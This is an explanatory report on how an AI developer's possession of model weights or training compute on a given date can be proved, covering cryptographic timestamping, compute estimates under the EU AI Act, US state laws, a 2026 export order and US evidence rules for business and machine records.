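# Proving when an AI developer held particular model weights or compute

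## What has to be proved, and what a date can show

An AI developer sometimes has to show that it had a certain trained model, or a certain amount of computing power, by a given date. Sometimes a regulator or a rival wants to show that the developer had it earlier than it admits. The question arises when a legal duty begins on a fixed day, or when two companies dispute who built a model first. Some of the evidence is ordinary paperwork, such as invoices and server logs. Some of it is cryptographic, and the main ideas behind it are much older than today's AI models. Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* described ways to date a digital file in 1991.

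### Weights, compute and hashes

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, plus the code that runs them. Training sets the weights. For a language model, a program feeds in text cut into tokens (word fragments), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. Developers save copies of the weights during training, partly because machines crash. Each saved copy is called a *checkpoint*, so one training run leaves many files, most of them from before the model was finished.

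People use *compute* to mean both the chips a developer can use and the number of calculations spent on a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer may have chips it has never used for training, or it may have the weights of a large model but hardly any chips, because it downloaded, bought or stole the weights. *Possession* means controlling the weights or chips at a given time. Renting chips in somebody else's data centre can count as possession, but just knowing that the chips or weights exist does not.

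A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, made by running the whole file through a public formula. The common SHA-256 formula produces a string of 64 characters. Anyone who runs the same file through it gets the same string, and changing a single bit of the file changes the string completely. Nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to start from a hash and build a file to fit it. A file must therefore exist before its hash does, as Bayer, Haber and Stornetta point out in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992).

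A developer can therefore publish the hash of a checkpoint and keep the checkpoint secret. Cryptographers call this published value a *commitment*. It must reveal nothing about the contents, and its author must be unable to pass off different contents as the original later. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) calls these properties hiding and binding. A *trusted timestamp* adds the date. NIST, the US standards institute, essentially defines it as a digitally signed statement, from an authority that others trust, that a certain file existed at a certain time. A public ledger can also establish the date.

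The *prover* makes a claim and the *verifier* checks it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to monitor large training runs, assumes that the prover may gain from breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still look compliant. That seems about the right degree of suspicion for a company facing a regulator.

### The running case

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A developer says that on 30 July 2025 it held both the final checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 24 trillion tokens, and the 10,000 chips used to train it. Parameters are the numbers in the weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, so the checkpoint fits on a pocket-sized drive.

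The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for the calculations behind a dense language model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from counting. Running one token forward through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice that, so four more. For the running case:

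6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (24 × 10¹²) = 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 1.0 × 10²⁵, slightly above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, which here gives a range of about 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²⁵, so the formula alone can't show whether the model is above the threshold. If the estimate is exact, the run crosses the threshold with less than 1% of its tokens left, so it could matter a good deal which checkpoint the developer held on the relevant date.

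A second way to calculate the same figure is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the run achieved. Suppose the chips are Nvidia H100s, for which the European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and they reach half of that peak, as in the Commission's worked example. Then 10,000 of them would need a little under 24 days, so the developer must have had them running by about 6 July. If the chips only arrived on 28 July, part of the developer's account must be wrong, however well it can date its checkpoint.

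### Why a model is awkward to date

Paper picks up traces of its history. Bayer and colleagues explain that earlier events shape a document and the document shapes later events, so an examiner can place it between the two. A digital file has no such tie to a physical medium, and someone can alter it without leaving a mark. Bruce Schneier, in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, calls it trivial to change the date stamp on a computer file. Whoever runs the machine can rewrite the "date modified" beside a checkpoint, and the date can also change unintentionally when an engineer moves the file to a new disk. Signing the file doesn't help by itself. Under Barker's *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (2009), a signing time that the signer merely declares gives no assurance unless there is some other reason to trust it. Haber and Stornetta advise dating the data itself, without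 relying on the medium.

A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original. If an inspector finds the 140-gigabyte checkpoint on the developer's server in October, that shows only that the developer had it in October. The file might have been there since July, or it might have arrived that morning from whoever actually trained it, and its contents would be the same either way. Shavit concedes that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably.

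Developers routinely convert weights from one file format to another, or round each number to fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding to four bits per number shrinks the checkpoint from 140 gigabytes to about 35. Either change produces a different hash, even though the model behaves almost as before. Balan and colleagues describe the same weakness in provenance labels, which document a media file's origin and history, where a change of format breaks any link that relies on a hash. They add that customers who can reach a model only through an online service may find it hard to tell one version from another.

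A hash identifies a file, while laws and contracts mostly refer to models. An evasive developer can therefore truthfully deny having had the file with a certain hash in July, even if it held a converted copy at the time. An honest developer that hashed a checkpoint in July and released a compressed version in September has to show that the compressed version came from the checkpoint.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

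The developer's statement about 30 July involves four related claims, though it sounds like one. People often treat evidence for one of them as evidence for another.

1. The checkpoint existed by 30 July.
2. This developer held it by 30 July.
3. The checkpoint did not exist before 30 July.
4. The developer held nothing else on 30 July: no other model of that size, no other chips.

The easiest thing to prove is that a file existed by a certain date. Bayer and colleagues propose causing an event, based on the document, that other people can observe. Printing the file's hash in a newspaper would do, as would getting a trusted timestamp for it. This is *latest-date proof*, because it fixes the latest date the file could have been created. It doesn't show how much earlier the file existed, so a checkpoint with a timestamp of 30 July may have been on a disk since March. The developer also has to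 act at the time, because a timestamp first obtained in October proves only that the file existed by October.

A timestamp does not show who held the file. Under the internet standard *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), the timestamping authority receives only a hash and must leave the requester's identity out of the stamp. Anyone who has the hash can request a stamp, even without the file. Suppose a partner company trains the model and emails its hash to the developer on 29 July. The developer gets a timestamp on 30 July and receives the weights in September. The stamp is genuine and matches the file, although the developer did not have the weights in July.

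Possession can still be proved in principle if the verifier asks questions at the time that only someone with access to the whole file could answer. Even then, the developer might be reading the file over a network from a machine that someone else controls. Without such a test, the claim rests on witnesses and records. Records may be *contemporaneous*, made at or near the time of the event, or *after-the-fact*, written once a dispute had begun or was expected.

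To show that something did *not* exist before a date, the prover needs *earliest-date proof*. Bayer and colleagues say that the document must report events nobody could have predicted, much like a hostage photographed with that day's newspaper. Barker describes a cryptographic version in which the verifier sends a fresh random number and the signer signs it together with the message, so the signature cannot be older than the number. A trusted timestamp on the signature then shows the latest date it could have been made. If a regulator sends a random number on 28 July and the developer has its signed reply timestamped on 30 July, the developer signed between those two dates.

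But this shows only that the signature is new. Barker notes that the signed message may be older than the random number, and the same is true of a checkpoint, just as a newspaper placed beside an old painting dates the photograph but not the painting. To date the weights, the developer must have included something unpredictable in the training, such as text about an event that nobody foresaw. Even then, a developer can take a model it finished in spring and train it for another hour on this week's news. The resulting file did not exist last week, but for most purposes it is still the spring model. Proof of an earliest date can therefore be strong for a file but rather weak for the model it contains.

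The hardest claim to prove is that the developer held nothing else, because it is a negative. The other claims at least involve a known object to examine, whereas this one depends on what the developer has not disclosed. A developer that timestamps one checkpoint may have ten more that it never mentioned. For weights, proving this claim looks nearly impossible, because they can fit on a small drive and no search can cover every place where one might be hidden.

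A large training run is easier to check for than a copy of the weights, because it needs thousands of chips, and chips can't be copied like files. Shavit proposes to show that a forbidden run did not happen partly by proving which other runs did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version called "compute accounting", in which the prover combines receipts for everything its chips have done. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the prover doesn't have to account for every hour, only to show that a large enough share of the chip-hours went to something other than a large training run.

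In the running case, 10,000 chips over the 90 days to 30 July provide 900,000 chip-days. On the assumptions above, the declared run used about 236,000. Unless the developer can explain a good part of the other 664,000, there is room for two more models of the same size. The calculation also depends on how efficiently the chips ran. A developer that reports a quarter of peak speed when it achieved half can hide a second run of the same size in the chip-days it attributes to the first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best achievable efficiency among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

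The sum covers only chips that the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues treat checking for hidden data centres as a separate task, which comes after accounting for the use of known ones. They think that states could eventually do both, using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work as well as monitoring devices, but they expect cheats to be able to get around the devices until research is much further along. Shavit points out that by 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that his scheme requires, and that governments may be unable even to locate some of them. Accounting therefore cannot rule out a training run small enough to fit on untracked chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) still classes verifying compute workloads as an open problem. Even complete accounts would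 cover only what the developer trained, and the developer could have received another model from somebody else.

### What each side would want to prove

An early date helps a developer if a rule exempts older models or if the developer wants credit for being first. The developer then needs latest-date proof and proof of possession, and may be tempted to back-date the file. The opposing regulator or rival will look for signs that the file is newer than the developer says, or that someone else held it on the claimed date.

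If a late date helps the developer, the positions swap. Suppose the developer told a regulator on 30 July that it had no such model yet. It would then want to prove that the checkpoint did not exist and that it held no other, which are the two hardest claims to establish. The regulator's job is much easier, because one authentic trace from before that date, such as an email containing the checkpoint's hash, is enough to show that the file existed. The regulator would still have to tie the file to the developer.

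If a developer is accused of stealing weights, the question is who trained them. No date for the file will show this, because both companies may have held identical weights by 30 July. The accused developer needs provenance, meaning evidence of the training itself and of the chips used for it.

People who rely on a pre-release safety test want to know that the testers had the checkpoint before the release date and that the public got the same model. They may also want to know that the developer was not holding back a stronger one.

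A developer usually has to create its best evidence before it knows which of these disputes it will be in. A public timestamp of 30 July would help it in a dispute over who was first, but would hurt it if it later wanted to deny that the model was ready, because anyone who obtains the file can compute its hash and match it to the timestamped hash.

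## Legal duties that depend on when a model or compute existed

Very few AI-specific rules depend on the day a developer first held a model's weights. Most depend on another event, such as the model's release or the developer learning that a training run would be large enough for the rule to apply. Proof that the developer held the checkpoint on 30 July 2025 is useful only if it helps to establish one of those events, and in several of the cases below it helps very little.

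### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models that can handle many different tasks. Providers have to evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and misuse. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

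Article 52 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger matters most in practice because developers plan large training runs and set aside the chips in advance. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate total compute before the main run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold.

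A developer that settles on 70 billion parameters and 24 trillion tokens can estimate its training compute the same day. If it did so on 1 June 2026 for a run starting in July, the notice would be due by 15 June, before the first checkpoint existed. An investigator who suspected a late notice would therefore learn very little from the hash of the final checkpoint. Planning documents and the chip contract would be much more useful because they can show what the developer knew and when.

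A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must still monitor its actual compute use and notify the Commission if the total passes 10²⁵ FLOP or is going to, so the time of crossing has legal consequences. In the running example, the run reached 10²⁵ FLOP after about 23.8 trillion tokens, which is about four and a half hours before the end at the speed assumed earlier. A checkpoint saved the day before would date from when the run was still under the threshold.

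The moment a model met the condition also matters if the developer never notifies the Commission. The Commission can then classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer, and the extra duties apply from that moment, however much later the Commission finds out.

The developer in the running case had a simpler deadline, because these duties began to apply only on 2 August 2025. The Commission expected to be notified within two weeks, by 16 August, by anyone who as of 2 August had trained, was training or was planning to train such a model for release after that date. Proof that the final checkpoint existed on 30 July does not change the developer's deadline, because a competitor that had only planned its run had the same one.

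With its notice, a developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument and later learns that the information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading, it can reverse its decision.

### An estimate on both sides of the threshold

The notice must give the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how the developer estimated it. In the running case, 1.008 × 10²⁵ rounds to 1.0 × 10²⁵, which is exactly the threshold. The presumption applies only above the threshold, so the rounded figure, taken literally, would not show that the developer had to send a notice.

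The 30% error margin makes this worse. The European Commission measures the margin against the figure the developer reports. If the true total is 1.008 × 10²⁵, any estimate between about 0.78 and 1.44 × 10²⁵ falls within the margin. Two careful engineers could therefore disagree about whether to notify for the same planned run.

The margin covers only honest error. The estimate must reflect the developer's best judgement, and the Commission expects a written record of the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. A developer that picks 0.78 for convenience breaks the rule, and if it then sends no notice, it risks the fine for failing to notify. An investigator could not detect this from the number alone and would have to compare it with the figures the developer used internally at the time, for instance to work out how many chips to book.

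A developer can also easily leave computation out of the total, which includes fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the generation of non-public synthetic training data, even samples the developer discarded. The total doesn't include safety tests or exploratory research. The figure of 1.008 × 10²⁵ covers the main run alone. Stopping that run five hours early would have kept it just under the threshold, but one day of fine-tuning on the same chips would have pushed the total back over.

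These details all come from guidelines that do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that ignores them takes a considerable risk.

### Release and the deadline of August 2027

Article 111 of the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring a general-purpose model into compliance if they placed it on the market before 2 August 2025. The 2026 amendments changed other parts of the article but not this rule. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the amended Act online.

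A developer that qualifies gets two extra years. The European Commission also won't require the developer to retrain the model to undo past steps that can't be reversed, and it accepts gaps in the information about training data if the developer discloses and justifies them. A developer with poor records from early 2025 would have good reason to want an early date for its model, and perhaps to fabricate one.

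But the deadline depends on the release date. A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Training the model or storing its weights isn't enough. If the developer in the running case released its model in September 2025, it would not get the later deadline, even if it could prove that it had the model on 30 July. Freshfields reads the rules the same way in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), which says that models released after 2 August 2025 must comply from the day they reach the market.

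Small changes to the facts can change the answer.

| What the developer did in 2025 | When the general duties apply |
| --- | --- |
| Held the final checkpoint on 30 July and released the model in September | From release |
| Sold EU customers access through an API (an interface for other companies' software) from 1 August | By 2 August 2027 |
| Used the model internally from 31 July to run a service for EU customers, and released it in September | By 2 August 2027, if the model was essential to the service |
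| Sold EU customers a half-trained checkpoint in July and released the finished model in September | Probably by 2 August 2027 |

Sales through an API leave plenty of outside evidence because customers have their own invoices and logs. Internal use is much harder to check, yet the European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties. A developer could therefore claim in 2026 that its September model had been sorting customer requests internally since 31 July, which the customers would not have noticed.

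Possession on 30 July matters here because a developer can't use a model it doesn't have. If a regulator shows that the checkpoint did not exist until August, the claim about that checkpoint fails. After showing that the checkpoint existed on 30 July, the developer still has to prove that it used the checkpoint and that the service depended on it.

The half-trained checkpoint in the table raises a different problem because the Commission takes a broad view of what a model is. A model's lifecycle begins when the main training run starts, and everything the provider does to the weights afterwards is development of the same model. The unfinished checkpoint and the finished one are therefore legally one model, and the later deadline covers a model's entire lifecycle. I doubt the Commission would approve of a token sale of unfinished weights on 1 August to get the later deadline, but its guidelines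 seem to allow it.

This broad view avoids some of the problems with hashes, because a model legally remains the same model when its own provider compresses or converts it. The provider only has to show that the original and the new file come from the same training run.

Another company that modifies the model generally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the running case, that threshold is about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that obtained the checkpoint on 30 July and trained it further on the same 10,000 chips would pass the threshold after about eight days.

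### Enforcement and record-keeping in the EU

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with providers its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

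Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 sets out the detailed procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation covers the technical means of access to a model, the choice of independent experts, the provider's access to the case file, and limitation periods.

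The law firm CMS noted that the Commission could require access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts them under the draft of this regulation. But an inspection in late 2026 comes more than a year after the date in the running case, so the inspector will need records from 2025 as well as the weights file.

Some of those records should exist because most of the relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code they can use to show compliance. Signatories keep detailed records of their safety and risk work for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They also keep old versions of each model's documentation for ten years after placing the model on the market, according to *Transparency, copyright, security* by the law firm Kennedys.

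The Act requires documentation of the training process and computing resources, so an old version of the documentation could show what the developer wrote about its compute in 2025. But the ten-year period starts only when the model is placed on the market, so it never starts for a model that the developer trains but never releases.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws that apply to developers of the most powerful AI models. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares these laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It recommends starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

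California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures for advanced models and to report incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). A developer must publish its report on a new model before or when it deploys the model, so it could hold finished weights for a year without owing that report. The deployment date is usually easy to prove, but it is harder to prove that the developer tested the same weights it released.

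New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, it applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue that train, or start to train, models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Because starting to train such a model counts, a company can come under the law before it has any finished weights. If the company disputes that it is covered, the evidence will again be mostly about its plans and chips, along with its accounts for the year.

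Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. It requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne (2026) notes that no other US jurisdiction requires this, and thinks the three states coordinated their laws, because the laws share their scope, definitions and main duties. An auditor's files could be useful evidence in a dispute about dates, since the developer did not write them. But an auditor examining safety practices may have no reason to record which checkpoint existed on which day.

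*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Under such a system, most of the records, and so most of the dates, will come from the developer.

The running case falls outside all three laws. None of them was in force on 30 July 2025, and 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold, so the uncertainty in the estimate is far too small to put the run over it. The same 10,000 chips at the same speed would have needed about 234 days to reach 10²⁶, so the run would have had to start in early December 2024. A developer whose chips arrived in June 2025 could use the delivery records to show that it had not trained a model of that size on them by 30 July. It would still have to address the suspicion that it had rented other chips.

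### Federal proposals

Congress was still considering proposals in October 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would override certain state laws on AI development for three years but leave much of the rest in place, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). LawAI compares the draft's transparency and incident-reporting duties to those of California and New York, and says the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee a system of independent auditors. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum was unsure whether the draft would advance in its current form.

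Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law will help only if it replaces the patchwork of state rules. If Congress overrides state laws for a fixed period, developers may have to prove whether they deployed a model before or after the rules changed.

### The export restriction of June 2026

A government can also impose a duty with almost no warning. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US order to suspend all access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by any foreign national. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026). Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department had lifted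 the controls by 1 July, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

The National Law Review, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Nobody doubted that Anthropic held the weights, but to show that it had complied, it would need evidence of who could use the models after the order arrived.

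Compliance with a rule based on nationality is difficult to prove. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access inside the country can count as an export (a "deemed export"). The National Law Review warns that a customer's foreign employees might reach a restricted model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent, without logging in to the AI company's service. A firm that keeps the model running for some users has to establish the nationality of all of them. If it turns the model off for everyone, it only has to show when the model stopped responding, and it can do that fairly well with server logs.

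The logs have to record the time of each request, however, because the date alone can't distinguish a permitted request on Friday afternoon from a forbidden one that evening. They also have to specify the time zone, because 5:21 pm in Washington was 21:21 GMT.

Model names can also obscure which model a customer used. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A customer's software may reach either of them under an alias, or switch to one automatically when another model is unavailable. A customer that wants to prove it stopped using them on 12 June needs a list of that day's requests and a record of how its software routed them.

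Possession would matter more under an order about moving the weights. Suppose that from 31 July 2025 an order had barred the developer in the running case from sending its checkpoint abroad, and inspectors found a copy at a foreign subsidiary in October. Sending the copy was not a breach if it arrived on 30 July, but probably was if it arrived on 1 August. The copy would be identical in either case, so the inspectors would have to rely on evidence of the transfer, such as network logs at both ends.

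An order like the one in June would cover the subsidiary's copy regardless of when it arrived, because foreign staff could still use the model. The developer would have to show that no foreign staff used it after the order took effect.

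## How courts and regulators treat undated and late-made records

Most of the evidence in disputes like these will be ordinary business records, and some will be undated or made after the events they describe. Suppose the developer in the running case searches a shared folder in October 2026 and finds an undated, unsigned one-page memo. In it, an engineer reports that the final checkpoint passed its checks, that it was in the company's release store on 30 July 2025, and that the 10,000 chips were free for other work.

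A court must answer three separate questions about this memo. The memo is *authentic* if it is what the developer claims it is, and *admissible* if the rules of evidence let the court consider it. Its *weight* is how far it persuades whoever decides the facts, and even an authentic, admissible memo may have none.

US federal courts require little proof that a record is authentic before admitting it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a developer that submits a memo needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Testimony from a colleague who remembers receiving the memo would probably be enough. The judge can admit the memo without believing the colleague, and the jury can still decide that it is fake.

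How much the developer has to show depends on how it describes the memo. If it offers the memo only as "a memo from our shared folder", the memo is easy to authenticate but proves very little. Describing it as "a memo written on 30 July 2025" would make it much more useful, but the developer would also need some evidence of the date.

For most questions of admissibility, the judge must find that the necessary facts are more likely true than not. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), but it isn't in the text of the general rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, wants to add it because some courts have mistakenly applied a lower standard.

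### What US courts require of a business record

US courts generally exclude *hearsay*, a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. They do so because the other side can't question the person who made it. The memo is hearsay if the developer offers it to prove where the checkpoint was on 30 July.

A developer's undated memo isn't hearsay when a regulator offers it against the developer, because a party's own statements don't count as hearsay when its opponent uses them. This rule normally covers what employees write about their work. An undated memo can therefore hurt a developer that denies having had the model more than it can help one that claims to have had it.

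A log that a storage system writes automatically is usually not hearsay, because no person made a statement. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reasons similarly about AI output, since nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

For records that people write, a developer will usually rely on the hearsay exception for business records in Rule 803(6). *§ 33.10 Business Records*, a section of an evidence treatise, traces the exception to the common-law "shop book" rule. The drafters trusted such records because businesses systematically check them and rely on them, and because people who regularly keep records develop precise habits. The exception has five elements.

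| Element of Rule 803(6) | How the developer might meet it |
| --- | --- |
| Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event | The engineer who ran the final checks entered the result in a register that day |
| The business kept the record in the course of a regular activity | The team uses the register to manage all its models |
| Making such a record was a regular practice | The team registers every finished checkpoint |
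| A custodian or other qualified witness shows all this, in person or by certificate | The head of infrastructure explains how the register works |
| The opponent does not show that the source, method or circumstances make the record untrustworthy | The regulator finds nothing suspicious in the register's history |

Late records fail the first element. The rule sets no number of days, so a court has to judge whether the record was made soon enough after the event to be reliable. An entry made the next morning will normally qualify. In *United States v. Kim* (1979), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a telex in which a Korean bank described deposits made more than two years earlier. The bank could have produced its original records of the deposits, but the telex was a new document.

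The weight of a record depends on how long after the event it was made. If the engineer writes on 12 August 2025 that the checkpoint is in the release store, her entry is a contemporaneous record of where it was that day. The same entry is weaker evidence of where it was on 30 July, even though no dispute had begun when she wrote it.

An undated record can meet this element. A witness, who doesn't have to be the record's author, can explain when staff normally filled in such records. This works much better for a form that the team completed after every training run than for a one-off memo.

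Under the older text of the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 803*, courts disagreed about which side bore the burden of proof on the last element, whether the record's source or the way it was prepared indicated a lack of trustworthiness. The amended rule, which the Supreme Court (2014) sent to Congress in April of that year, puts that burden on the opponent. A regulator that suspects a register must therefore find something wrong with it, for example that someone typed all the July entries on a single afternoon in October. This will be hard if the developer's software keeps no edit history.

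Rule 803 also has an exception that lets a party use the absence of an entry to prove that an event didn't happen, if the business regularly recorded events of that kind. A developer that denies having had a finished model in July could offer a register with no such model in it. But the developer wrote the register, and would have left the model out if it wanted to hide it. The regulator would want to compare the register with a record where the model would be harder to hide, such as the storage bill.

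The hearsay exception for "ancient documents" used to admit statements in any authentic document at least 20 years old, on the theory that the document was probably older than the dispute. *Rule Changes Make It Easier to Authenticate ESI* (2018) ridicules the idea that a document becomes trustworthy on its twentieth birthday. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2016) proposed limiting the exception to documents prepared before 1998, because the drafters worried about the enormous quantity of digital information that would soon be old enough to qualify. That limit is now the rule, so the exception does not cover records of modern AI models.

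### Records prepared for a lawsuit

A court can exclude a record even if it was made promptly. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad wanted to use a statement that the train's engineer, who had since died, gave two days after an accident at a level crossing. The railroad argued that it took such statements after every accident, so they were part of its regular business. The Supreme Court disagreed, finding that the statements' primary use was "in litigating, not in railroading".

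Courts now mostly treat *Palmer* as a case about the motive for making a record. If a developer's lawyers ask engineers during a dispute to write down when each checkpoint was finished, a court would probably exclude the answers because they were written for the dispute, even if the company had a policy of collecting them. The engineers can still testify about the dates. A developer that wants to use its records should have made them for a reason related to its work, such as deciding which checkpoint to release.

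Courts can still accept a late printout if the data behind it was entered around the time of the events it records. In *U-Haul International v. Lumbermens Mutual Casualty* (2009), a federal appeals court accepted computer summaries of insurance payments that a company had printed for the lawsuit. Staff had entered the data around the time of each payment, and the court judged timeliness by the date of entry rather than the date of printing.

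On the same reasoning, the developer can print its checkpoint register in October 2026 and offer the entries from July 2025 as evidence, provided it prints them unaltered. In *Potamkin Cadillac v. B.R.I. Coverage* (1994), another appeals court rejected a report that an insurance broker had compiled from its accounting database, because the work had required a good deal of selection and interpretation. A list of every checkpoint saved in July is a printout, but a spreadsheet in which an engineer works out from the logs when training "effectively finished" is a new analysis. The developer would need a witness, and probably an expert, to defend that analysis.

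The *U-Haul* reasoning also holds only if the database still contains what people entered at the time. Someone with administrator access can often change an entry without leaving a trace, and a printout won't show the change. The regulator should ask who had that access and whether a backup from August 2025 survives, which it could compare line by line with the current register.

### Certificates for machine records and copies

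Two additions to Federal Rule of Evidence 902 took effect in December 2017 and made digital records cheaper to authenticate. A party that gives the other side notice can prove that the records are genuine with a written certificate from a qualified person, instead of bringing that person to court.

Rule 902(13) covers a record generated by "an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result", as printed in *Weissenberger's Federal Evidence* (Carolina Academic Press, 2019). The storage log for the release store would be a typical case. The person certifying it should explain how the system records the time and where its clock gets the time. If the developer could set the clock, the certificate proves little about the date, even if the software worked reliably.

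Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The usual method is to compare hashes. Suppose a forensic examiner copies the 140-gigabyte checkpoint from the developer's server on 14 October 2026 and finds that the copy and the original have the same SHA-256 hash. The certificate then shows that the court has the same file that was on the server on 14 October, but not whether the developer had it in July 2025.

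The hash is much more useful if the register also contains it. If the entry for 30 July 2025 includes the same 64 characters, the entry is about this file, and the parties can then argue about when somebody wrote it.

A certificate settles only authenticity, so the opponent can still argue that the record is hearsay or irrelevant, or that the jury shouldn't believe it. A developer without a certificate can authenticate a system's output under Rule 901(b)(9) by having a witness describe the system and show that it produces accurate results. Critics think this rule confuses authenticity with reliability. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the committee's reporter cautioned in an October 2025 memo that abolishing the rule could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence.

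### The stalled rule on AI evidence

The federal committee has also spent three years considering whether AI needs its own evidence rules. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers a machine's conclusions without an expert witness, and those conclusions would count as expert testimony if a person gave them. The party would have to show that the conclusions rest on sufficient data and reliable methods.

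The committee published the rule for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that the rule could cover evidence that courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

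In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to recommend proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 and resumed work on its text. The committee's redraft covers only "artificial intelligence", normally requires an expert to explain the system, and requires notice to the other side. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. At a meeting in Boston on 15 October, panelists still struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

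The rule would have changed little for most evidence about dates, because a server log records events and a hash program does arithmetic, and neither produces anything like an expert's opinion. It could matter for a tool used to compare two checkpoints and infer that one was trained from the other. Under the redraft, a developer that used an AI system for this comparison would ordinarily have to bring an expert who could explain it, though a court would probably want one today as well.

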